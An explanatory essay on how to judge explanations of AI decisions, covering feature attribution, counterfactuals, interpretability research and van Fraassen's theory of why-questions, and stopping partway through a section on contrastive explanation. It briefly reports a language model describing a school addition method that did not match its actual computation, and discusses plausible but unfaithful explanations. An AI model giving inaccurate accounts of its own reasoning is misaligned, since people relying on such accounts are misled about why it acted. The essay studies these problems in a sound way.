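# What Counts as a Correct Explanation of an AI System's Decision

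## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may refuse a loan, suggest a diagnosis or rank a job application, and the person affected, or someone responsible for the result, may ask why. An explanation is an account of why the system produced one output and not another. People have wanted such explanations for about as long as the systems have existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). It worked from rules that people had written, so an explanation could list the rules that applied. Many systems now contain a trained model instead, which has no written rules to list. Researchers have developed several ways to explain such a model's decisions, and these can give different answers about the same decision.

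### What a trained model is

A model is a mathematical function that uses arithmetic to turn input numbers into output numbers. Suppose a hospital uses one to pick out emergency patients for an urgent chest scan. Everything the model receives about a patient is its input, and each item in the input, such as age, heart rate or blood oxygen, is a feature. The model's output is a score between 0 and 1. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.60, and its software flags any patient who scores at least that much, so it flags a patient who scores 0.70.

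The hospital sets the threshold, which is not part of the model. Martens and colleagues point out that an AI system can also combine several models with business rules, blacklists and other logic, so a good explanation of a model's score may still miss the reason for the decision.

Nobody decided how much a fast heart rate should count. Engineers pick the general form of the function and then run a training procedure, which adjusts numbers inside the function, called parameters, until the scores fit the outcomes in a large set of past records. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This matters little when a model has only a handful of parameters, since anyone can read them. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting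 Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But a neural network of the kind behind today's chatbots has billions of parameters or more, and its input passes through many layers of arithmetic. The network's internal state at any one point in that computation is a list of numbers called its activation.

Developers can print all of these numbers, but the printout doesn't show what they mean. Labeling the network's individual units, its neurons, one by one mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have neurons.

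Publishing a model's parameters does not solve the problem. Anyone can study the parameters of the Apertus language models, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026), their technical report, states, "We do not claim to understand the internal behavior of the released models". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

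### The kinds of explanation on offer

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The two most discussed methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which tests the model without looking inside it. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

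SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, starts from a base value, which is the model's average score over patients in general. It then adds the patient's own features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the expected score. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all orders. Suppose the hospital's model had only two features and a base value of 0.20. Adding the oxygen reading first raises the expected score to 0.40, and adding the heart rate then raises it to 0.70, so oxygen gets 0.20 and heart rate gets 0.30. In the opposite order, heart rate raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30 and oxygen adds the remaining 0.40. The averages are 0.30 for oxygen and 0.20 for heart rate, which together with the base value add up to exactly 0.70, the patient's score.

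LIME's weights aren't guaranteed to add up in this way. SHAP is less stable in practice than the arithmetic suggests, because for most models it has to estimate its averages from samples. Martens and colleagues note that two runs on the same case can pick out different features as important. Neither method shows how the model gets from the features to the score, a limit that Barez and colleagues say applies to input attribution in general.

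A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. For the scan patient, the explanation might be that a blood oxygen of 95 percent instead of 89, with everything else the same, would have given a score of 0.45 and no flag. Such explanations are appealing because they don't require looking inside the model. They describe how the output depends on facts about the patient, and anyone who can rerun the model can check them.

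A language model can also be asked for a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes an example where this account didn't match the model's computation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the company's model Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. The researchers looked inside the network and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit.

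Looking inside the model in this way gives an account of its internal mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They identified patterns in the model's activations that stand for Dallas, Texas and the answer "Austin", with the earlier patterns promoting the later ones. (Researchers in this field also call such patterns features, but they are not input features.) To check this account, the team suppressed the Texas pattern and put in a California pattern from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

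This kind of explanation goes deepest and takes the most work. The same team got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and says that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers have since begun to supplement their safety evaluations with such techniques, but leaves open how much practical value the techniques add.

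### True, understood, useful

People who call an explanation correct may mean that it is true of the model, that its reader understands it, or that it serves some purpose. An explanation can have any one of these merits without the others. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) illustrates the difference between truth and understanding with the example of physics teachers, who begin with Newton's theory, which is not strictly accurate, because students understand more that way than if they began with relativity.

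Suppose the hospital's model flagged the patient mainly because of a code for the ward that admitted her, which takes in the sickest people. A complete printout of the model's arithmetic, parameter by parameter, would be accurate, but the doctor on duty could not follow it and it would not help her.

Or she might receive the message "Reason: recent fever". She would understand it immediately, but it is false, and she would recheck a temperature that had no bearing on the flag.

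The screen might instead show colored highlighting over the patient's notes, which the vendor has rigged. A separate error-detecting program rates each score, then highlights random medical words if the rating is good and random punctuation if it is bad. The highlighting doesn't show what moved the score, and the doctor couldn't say what the colors mean. But she learns to look twice when punctuation is highlighted, and she catches more of the model's mistakes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) introduced the original version of this example to show that better decisions by users are no evidence that an explanation is true.

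### Faithfulness and plausibility

The same paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility in the form that the rest of the field relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did or would do. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg took both notions from earlier writers, but complained that researchers often confused the two and wanted each defined and measured separately. They were concerned about cases such as a judge receiving a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts with confidence on a reason the model never used.

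Such explanations are easy to produce. A text generator trained on explanations that people have written will produce ones that resemble a person's, but nothing ties them to the model being explained. Anthropic suggests that Claude may say it carried the 1 for a similar reason, because it learned to explain sums from people's explanations but learned to do sums separately. Readers can't easily notice the problem. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A test of faithfulness therefore has to examine the model itself.

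Faithfulness is not enough either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), examines text classifiers built in two stages. The first stage selects words from the text, and the second decides from those words alone. Most researchers would accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the second stage uses nothing else. But the first stage could make the decision itself and signal it through the position of the words it selects, with early words for one answer and late words for another. A reader who studied the words themselves would then learn nothing about why the classifier gave its answer.

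To test whether the patterns carried such information, the researchers trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On a news-sorting task where guessing is right 25 percent of the time, it predicted the decisions of three such systems with 35 to 42 percent accuracy. The paper concedes that this does not prove the systems use the pattern, but the result suggests that a guarantee about which words a system received is a weak form of faithfulness.

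Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw a much harsher conclusion from the same loss of information.

### Explaining and justifying

An explanation gives the reason why the model produced its output, while a justification gives a reason to think the output right or the use of the model acceptable. In a footnote, Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who might trust a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. Similarly, the ward code explains why the model flagged the patient, but a doctor may well think it a poor reason for a scan. Conversely, if the scan finds a blood clot, that shows the flag was right but not why the model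 raised it.

Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system denied a borrower credit and asking why the borrower is not creditworthy. The first question is about the system, while the second is about the borrower's actual circumstances, which the model may track only through a convenient proxy.

The literature does not always distinguish explanation from justification. Martens and colleagues list justifying individual decisions among the purposes of explanation, and Yao treats arguments for using a model as a distinct type of explanation. This makes some sense, because an organization that acts on a model's output probably owes people both. But an organization facing a complaint has an obvious motive to offer a justification when asked for an explanation, and the person complaining may not notice the substitution.

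### Who asks, and what for

Wachter and colleagues identify three aims an explanation can serve for the person affected by a decision: understanding why it was made, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what would have to change to get a better result next time. Advice on what to change is called recourse. An explanation can serve one aim and fail another. For example, if a decision depended on something the person cannot change, the explanation may give them excellent grounds to contest it but no recourse.

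The operator is the organization that runs the system, or the member of its staff who acts on the output. The doctor with the flagged patient has to decide whether to accept the model's output in this case, and the hospital may have to answer to the patient afterwards. Neither needs the detail a developer needs.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Developers could not have found this from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

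Auditors, including regulators, check whether a system complies with the law or with an organization's own standards. They tend to want formal documentation that would overwhelm a patient or a borrower, as well as information an operator might prefer to leave out. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman which changes to her income, job tenure and loan size would have won approval, but doesn't tell her that being a man would also have sufficed. Everything in her explanation may be true, but an auditor who saw only that explanation would miss the violation.

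Whoever the asker is, giving or judging an explanation involves the same decisions, in roughly this order:

1. State the question: which output, of which system, and what kind of reason the asker wants.
2. Choose the comparison case, meaning the other outcome or the other input that the explanation sets against the actual one.
3. Decide what the explanation may leave out or distort for this asker and this purpose.
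4. Where the model works with something that has no human equivalent, find a way to convey it or admit the gap.
5. Test the explanation against the model's behavior.
6. If the explanation is the model's own account of itself, test that account as a claim like any other.
7. Check whether the simplifications would deceive the person who relies on them.
8. Grade the result for the use someone will make of it.

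## State the question the explanation must answer

The wording of a request for an explanation often leaves open what the person wants to know. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives the example of a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true but sounds impudent, because the father probably expected to hear that guests were coming. If the two were rewiring the house and the father feared he had caused a short circuit that bypassed the switch, the same reply would be just what he needed.

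Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so nobody can judge the explanation without knowing the question. Earlier philosophers mostly treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. He adds a third element, context, which includes what the people talking already accept and what interests them. His examples come from science and everyday life, but the theory suits AI decisions well, because far more true statements can be made about any one output of a trained model than anybody could want.

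### The tower and the shadow

According to Carl Hempel's older theory, we explain a fact by deducing it from a scientific law and other facts. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, illustrates the problem with this theory using a tower and its shadow. The height of the tower and the angle of the sun determine the length of the shadow. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 175-foot tower casts a shadow of about 303 feet. But we can also deduce the tower's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, and most people would deny that the shadow explains the tower's height.

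Van Fraassen responds with a short story. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime, and asks why it has to be so long. His host, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 years old by then. The shadow's length follows from the tower's height, the position of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. But that night a housemaid tells the guest that the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. The tower had to be high enough for that, so in her account the shadow explains the tower's height.

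Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, objected that the Chevalier's intention, rather than the length of the shadow, explains the tower's height. Cani, who reports the objection, concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the puzzle in the form in which Hempel's theory raised it. That seems right, since a shadow cannot cause a tower to be built. But the story shows that two people can agree on every measurement and still explain in opposite directions, because one takes the question to be about light and the other about what the builder wanted.

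The same reversal can happen with the hospital's threshold of 0.60 for an urgent chest scan. Suppose the scanner can take 30 urgent patients a day, and the hospital chose 0.60 because about 30 patients a day score at least that high. The threshold determines how many patients are flagged, but the hospital's wish to flag about 30 a day explains why the threshold is 0.60.

### What makes up a why-question

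Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with three things taken together, which he writes as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the statement for which someone wants a reason, such as "the software flagged this patient".

X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first. Sometimes the choice of contrast class decides whether there is any answer. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only a few of them get it. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers do not, the answer is that he had syphilis. But suppose the other members of his country club have all had untreated syphilis too, and none of them has paresis. If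 she asks why he has it when they do not, no answer is available.

R is the relevance relation, the kind of reason the person wants. An engineer who asks why an electrical conductor in a power station has warped may want the events that led up to the warping. An engineer who already knows those events may want the standing conditions that let them cause the warping, such as a strong magnetic field. Or the engineer may think, perhaps mistakenly, that the warping serves a function in the station, and want to know what that function is.

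Van Fraassen argues that the answers to such questions can't be combined into one full explanation, however thorough the explainer. He uses Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal car crash. A physician attributes the death to hemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and considers what would have happened with a clear view, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and considers what would have happened with good brakes. Van Fraassen's point is that each keeps fixed what the other varies, and nobody can keep a factor fixed and vary it at the same time.

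He goes further and says that even an omniscient being would not have "the complete explanation" of an event. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that information is not itself an answer. Developers with access to all of a model's parameters are in a similar position, except that they often cannot find the information they need.

### Direct answers, and questions that do not arise

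A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". An example is "The software flagged this patient, in contrast to not flagging her, because her blood oxygen was 89 percent". Van Fraassen calls A the core of the answer. Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of the contrast class X are false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A is the kind of reason the question calls for. He leaves the question of whether A is also a good reason for a later stage.

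It follows that a why-question has three presuppositions, and an AI decision can violate any of them:

- **The topic is true.** An applicant asks why the bank's AI refused her a loan, when in fact a clerk had turned down the application for a missing signature and the model never ran.
- **Nothing else in the contrast class is true.** A doctor asks why the software flagged this patient and not the man in the next bed, when it flagged both.
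- **At least one true statement is a reason of the required kind.** Many chatbots pick each word by a weighted random draw. If "large" and "big" had the same probability, nothing about the model explains why it wrote "large". Van Fraassen has a similar example from physics, which can explain why a uranium atom decays but not why it decays at one moment and not another.

People usually have to decide whether to answer a question before they know whether all three presuppositions hold. Van Fraassen therefore makes whether a question arises depend on K, the theory and information that the people in the conversation accept. The question arises if K implies the first two presuppositions and does not rule out the third. So a question may arise for one person and not for another. The loan applicant's question arises for her, because she has a letter saying that an automated system refused her, but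 not for the bank, which has the log.

When a question rests on a false presupposition, the proper response is to say which presupposition is false. The bank should tell the applicant about the signature. This correction is easy to neglect when software produces the explanations, because an attribution method such as SHAP will produce numbers for any input to the model, whether or not the model's score played a part in the decision.

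### Judging the answer

Van Fraassen says he has "rather less confidence" in his three-part account of how to tell good answers from bad ones.

The simplest test is whether the core of the answer is likely to be true, given K. If K implies that the core is false, K rules out the answer. The message "Reason: recent fever" fails this test if the patient's record shows a normal temperature.

The next criterion is how far the answer favors the topic over its rivals. Everyone already knows that the topic is true, so given all that they know, its probability is 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore sets aside the knowledge that the topic is true, along with whatever implies it, and evaluates the answer using only the remaining knowledge, which he calls K(Q). He admits that he can say little about how to choose K(Q), and observes that the other theories he discusses offer little guidance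 either.

The choice of background changes the explanation of an AI decision. A counterfactual explanation uses the rest of the patient's record as the background, and given that record, her oxygen reading determines whether the software flags her. SHAP uses patients in general as the background, and relative to them, the same reading only raises the expected score by some amount. The two results don't contradict each other, but anyone who reports either result should name the background.

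An answer that makes the topic certain and its rivals impossible gets the highest marks. A weaker answer can still do well if it shifts probability toward the topic. Perhaps surprisingly, it can even do well while making the topic less probable than before. Van Fraassen gives an example with a thousand alternatives, of which E1 is the topic:

| Alternative | Probability before the answer | Probability after the answer |
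|---|---|---|
| E1, the topic | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| Each of E2 to E10 | 0.099 | about 0.0009 |
| Each of E11 to E1000 | about 0.00001 | about 0.0009 |
| All one thousand together | 1 | 1 |

Before the answer, nine rivals were exactly as probable as the topic. Afterwards the topic is about 99 times as probable as any rival, although its own probability has gone down. (A reprint of the chapter, *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gives each rival a probability of 10/999,000 after the answer where the book has 910/999,000. With the reprint's figure the thousand alternatives would add up to only about 0.10, with the rest of the probability lying outside the class. This looks like a misprint, since the question presupposes that one of the alternatives is true.)

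Van Fraassen names two factors in favoring, though he proposes no formula for it. The topic's odds against its closest rivals should go up, and the number of rivals at those odds should go down. His own example meets only the first condition. The odds rise from even to about 99 to 1, but the number of closest rivals also rises, from 9 to 999. Most people would still accept that the answer singles out the topic, so the number of rivals presumably matters much less than the odds.

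Overall averages can also hide that an answer favors the topic. In an example that van Fraassen takes from Nancy Cartwright, the probability of heart disease is one half, both overall and among smokers. But among people who exercise, it is 1/8 overall and 1/6 for smokers, and among people who don't exercise, it is 3/4 overall and 1 for smokers. Smoking makes heart disease more likely in both groups. The effect disappears from the overall figures only because the smokers in the example exercise more than other people. So "because Tom smokes" is a reasonable answer to why Tom has heart disease, and someone who checked only the overall figures would wrongly reject it.

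The rest of the evaluation compares the answer with other possible answers, which may be more likely to be true or may favor the topic more. Another answer may also make the first one irrelevant, which philosophers call screening off. In van Fraassen's example, a university admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to the departments that were harder to get into, so the choice of department screens off sex as an explanation of the admission decisions.

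Suppose a university's history department admits 20 percent of applicants of either sex and its engineering department admits 60 percent. If 80 of 100 women apply to history and 80 of 100 men apply to engineering, the university admits 28 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men. Janet, who applied to history, is rejected. "Because she is a woman" seems to favor that outcome, since 72 percent of women are rejected and only 48 percent of men. But once we know that she applied to history, her chance of rejection is 80 percent, and learning her sex does not change it. The department screens off her sex, so "because she applied to history" is the better answer.

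This holds for the question about Janet. A person who asks why the university admits a smaller share of women is asking a different question, and might go on to ask why the departments that women prefer have so few places. An auditor checking a hiring model for discrimination will often need to ask both kinds of question.

Screening off needs some care with neural networks. The activations in a network's last layer fix the score, whatever the input was, so they screen off any single fact about the patient. But a list of those activations is not a better answer for the doctor than "her oxygen was 89 percent". For van Fraassen, one statement counts against another only if it also answers the question, and the doctor was asking about the patient. Even when two answers to the same question concern a process where each state determines the next, he concludes only that an answer that screens off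 the other is better "in some respect".

### What may count as relevant

Kitcher and Salmon (1987) gave the best-known objection to the theory in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. They argued that the theory's formal definition places no limit on the relevance relation, so almost any truth can explain almost any other. According to Cani, they still considered the theory the best available treatment of how context affects explanation.

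Kitcher's recipe, which Cani quotes, starts with two true statements, A and B. The topic is B, and the contrast class contains B and its denial. We then define a relevance relation that holds only between A and this topic and contrast class. This makes "Because A" the only direct answer to "Why B?", so "Paris is in France" can explain why the software flagged the patient.

In their more vivid example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, the contrast class contains other dates in that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. An accurate description of the stars and planets at his birth then qualifies as an answer, and an astrologer could derive the date from it. Kitcher and Salmon say we should reject the question because, according to twentieth-century science, astral influence is not a relevance relation.

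Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen would reject it too. Following Alan Richardson, they cite van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science sets the range of possible factors, and context determines which of them are relevant. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen would reject the Kennedy question before considering any answer to it.

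The book doesn't fit this reply neatly. When van Fraassen discusses the warped conductor, he says that a request for the events leading up to the warping allows even "spells cast by witches" as relevant, because answers are evaluated later. This seems to filter answers rather than questions. But with modern science as the background, filtering answers would also work here. The position of the planets at Kennedy's birth doesn't change the probability of his dying on any given date, so it doesn't favor the topic. Kitcher and Salmon are right that the definition contains no restriction, but van Fraassen could add one.

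They also argue that a real restriction on relevance would conflict with van Fraassen's view that science aims only to get the observable facts right, because it would commit him to an objective virtue of theories beyond that. Lloyd and Anderson deny this, arguing that scientists can tell which relations are objective only by consulting their best theories. People who explain AI decisions don't need to settle this dispute, because they can accept that there is a fact about which inputs a model's score depends on without adopting a philosophy of science.

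This suggests that, for AI, a factor is relevant only if it made a difference in the model, so that changing it would have changed the output. Neither the location of Paris nor the planets meet this condition.

The restriction also gives the right result where relying on accepted science would give the wrong one. Suppose a lender's model takes the applicant's star sign as an input and refuses someone it would have approved as a Capricorn. Astrology is false, but the star sign is a correct answer to why the model refused the loan, because the answer depends on how the model works. Ruling out that answer as unscientific would protect the lender.

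It also helps with the problem of the tower. Suppose a certain ward code and a certain floor number always appear together in a hospital's records, because the ward occupies that floor. No statistics on those records could separate the two. Philosophers who argue about the extinction of a species can't rerun it with one fact changed, but an analyst can change the ward code in the input, leave the floor number alone, and run the model again.

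The restriction still allows too many factors, because most inputs make some difference to a score. Van Fraassen makes a similar point about the Irish elk. Its survival might have depended on slight changes in its speed, its hooves or its food supply, but biologists who explain its extinction mention its enormous antlers. So context still has to determine which factor the person asking this question needs to know about.

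The restriction is also too narrow for some perfectly good questions. The hospital's reason for choosing its threshold, for instance, lies outside the model.

### One flag, several correct answers

Suppose the patient who scored 0.70 is in the bed next to a man who has the same readings but came from a different ward and scored 0.55. The following answers can then all be correct.

| Question | Kind of reason | Answer |
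|---|---|---|
| What in her readings led the software to flag her? | An input that made a difference | Her blood oxygen was 89 percent |
| Why did it flag her and not the man in the next bed? | An input that made a difference | The model received a different ward code |
| Why does a score of 0.70 lead to a flag? | A rule | The hospital flags everyone who scores 0.60 or more |
| Why is the threshold 0.60? | A purpose | The scanner can take about 30 urgent patients a day |
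| Why does the ward code raise the score? | The history of the model | Patients from that ward had more blood clots in the training records |
| Why might she have a clot? | A medical cause | She had surgery last week, which the model had no record of |

The first two questions call for the same kind of reason and differ only in their contrast class. Citing oxygen doesn't answer the second, because the two patients have the same reading. The last question isn't about the AI system, although a worried patient may well phrase it as "Why did the computer flag me?"

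These answers can all be true at once, so it is easy to substitute one for another. If an auditor asks why the ward code raises the score and the hospital replies that it flags everyone who scores above 0.60, the reply is true but doesn't answer the question. Testing the reply against the model would only confirm that it is true, so the auditor has to compare it with the question to find the problem.

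### Pragmatic accounts of AI explanation

Several philosophers have based accounts of AI explanation on similar ideas. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) treat an explanation as an act of communication. It is good to the extent that it gives an audience information they can use to draw the inferences they need for some purpose. On this view, a claim that a model is explainable must specify to whom, by whom, and for what purpose.

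One of Nyrup and Robinson's cases is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months. It was right 88 percent of the time on data from outside the original study. Its makers called it interpretable, partly because it is a linear function of only nine inputs, which describe the patient's condition and activity in known brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier findings. They say its explainability needs to be assessed separately for a physician deciding whether to deploy it and for a physician reasoning about a particular patient.

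Sometimes the audience wants a different explanation from the one developers expect to give. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

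A simple rule isn't always enough either. In another of their examples, a model predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in one group of pixels in the city's camera images. If those pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, a traffic engineer can see why the rule works and when roadworks might break it. If they show a parking lot in another part of the city, the engineer understands what the pixels depict but not why they predict jams. If they are scattered across several cameras, the engineer can't relate them to traffic at all.

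Van Fraassen focuses on what the people in the conversation want to know. Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes that matter to whoever is discussing the explanation, who may not be its audience. Their approach lets a regulator say that borrowers should be able to contest a refusal, even if most borrowers would be content with a polite letter.

Nyrup and Robinson accept an awkward consequence of their account. Adapting Kitcher and Salmon's example, they imagine relatives who ask why an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose of the explanation is to help them tell themselves a coherent story, an astrological explanation is a good one. Nyrup and Robinson add that this is rarely the only purpose, and that giving relatives only a coherent story is arguably paternalistic and manipulative. They prefer to argue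 that ethical point openly rather than build it into the definition of a good explanation.

That is a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation is good for someone. It is less helpful for judging whether an explanation is correct, because truth is then required only if somebody includes it among the purposes. If only what made a difference in the model counts as relevant, the astrological story fails as an account of the prediction, even if it comforts the family.

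In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise the framework to treat explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. They apply it to feature attribution, interface design and AI lessons in classrooms, and argue that the quality of an explanation depends on the participants' goals, tools and context as well as on its faithfulness. The change fits van Fraassen's theory in at least one respect. People often find out what they were asking only when the first answer disappoints them, and they can't clarify their question if the explanation is a single message on a screen.

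In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez argues that researchers should first settle what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision, because otherwise their methods of explanation have no clear goal. He is also willing to relax the requirement that an explanation be strictly true.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher take the opposite view in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They argue that neural networks need no special theory of explanation, because familiar accounts, Hempel's among them, apply to a network as they would to any other scientific phenomenon. People struggle instead to understand the explanation, so they need interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to follow.

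A network's parameters and input do imply its output, so Hempel's pattern fits networks better than it fits most of biology. But the problem with the tower arises here too. An analyst can sometimes calculate the patient's oxygen reading from her score and the rest of her record, yet the score does not explain the reading. The two views also differ over what an organization owes the people it makes decisions about. If a lender gives a rejected applicant every parameter of its model and a copy of her own record, then on Hempel's theory it has explained the refusal, even if she cannot understand any of it. On van Fraassen's theory, the lender has given her the material for an explanation but has not answered her question.

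## Choose the comparison case

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he was a robber at all. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells this story, which the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used to show that an explanation depends on which alternative the asker has in mind.

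The foil is the alternative the asker has in mind, one member of what van Fraassen calls the contrast class. Miller surveyed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other, and considers people's use of foils perhaps the most important finding. People tend to ask why when an event surprises them, so the foil is often the outcome they expected.

The explainer can also infer from the foil what the asker already understands. Someone who asks why a program labeled a picture a crow rather than a magpie can see that it shows a bird. Mentioning the beak and feathers doesn't help, because a magpie has those too. A good answer mentions the white coloring that a magpie has and this bird lacks.

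### Lipton's difference condition

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition, a rule for explaining why P happened rather than Q. The explanation must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening.

By this rule, a patient's ward code explains why the hospital's software flagged her and not the man in the next bed, because nothing in his record corresponds to it. Her low blood oxygen doesn't explain the difference, because his was just as low.

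Lipton's condition is stricter than an earlier one by David Lewis. Lewis explained why he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 by saying that Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. In his view, this works because the invitation would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, although it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

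Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, denied that such questions need a theory of their own. He argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why is P true and Q false?" Lipton replied that answering this would take far more explanation than the asker wants, and Miller supports him with the example of a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. If we know only that the program counted four wings, we can't give the full cause of its answer, "bee". But we can say why it answered "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly has two wings. This helps in practice with large models, because the explainer only has to find the differences between the two cases.

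### Miller's two forms of question

Miller defines Lipton's condition formally and distinguishes two forms of question. One form, "Why P rather than Q?", is about a single case. Q, the foil, is hypothetical, and P and Q cannot both be true. An example is "Why did the software flag the patient rather than leave her unflagged?"

"Why P here but Q there?" compares two cases that both happened, such as the patient and the man in the next bed. Miller calls the outcome in the other case a surrogate. The two cases can also involve different versions of a model, as when a borrower asks why the bank's new model refused her although the old one had approved her. One can also ask why two versions gave the same answer.

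Miller's definition relies on a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that say how some of them depend on others. Following the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, Miller counts a group of variable values as an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. Different values for those variables would have prevented the outcome, with certain other variables held at their actual values.
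3. The group contains nothing superfluous.

A contrastive cause is a pair of such groups, or of parts of them. One half lists values that helped cause the actual outcome, and the other lists values of the same variables that would have helped cause the foil or did help cause the surrogate. The halves must differ on every variable they list and include as many such variables as possible. An explanation gives the asker whatever part of the contrastive cause they did not already know.

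In Miller's insect program, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, so an explanation of why an insect was classified as one rather than the other leaves out legs and eyes. It cites the differences, which are that a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Miller proves that changing all the differences to the values of the foil (the comparison case) would produce the foil. Sometimes nothing could have produced the foil. If a borrower asks why she did not get a larger loan than the model can ever approve, the right response is to tell her that the model can't approve a loan that large.

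The definition assumes that the explainer knows the causal model, which nobody does for the inside of a large neural network. But if the question is only about inputs, the explainer can treat the input features as the variables and the whole network as one equation, then run the network to see what the equation does.

### When the asker leaves the foil unspoken

The easiest way to find an unspoken foil is to ask what the person had expected. This is less practical in software that gives advice all day. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people generally dislike having to decide before the AI gives its advice.

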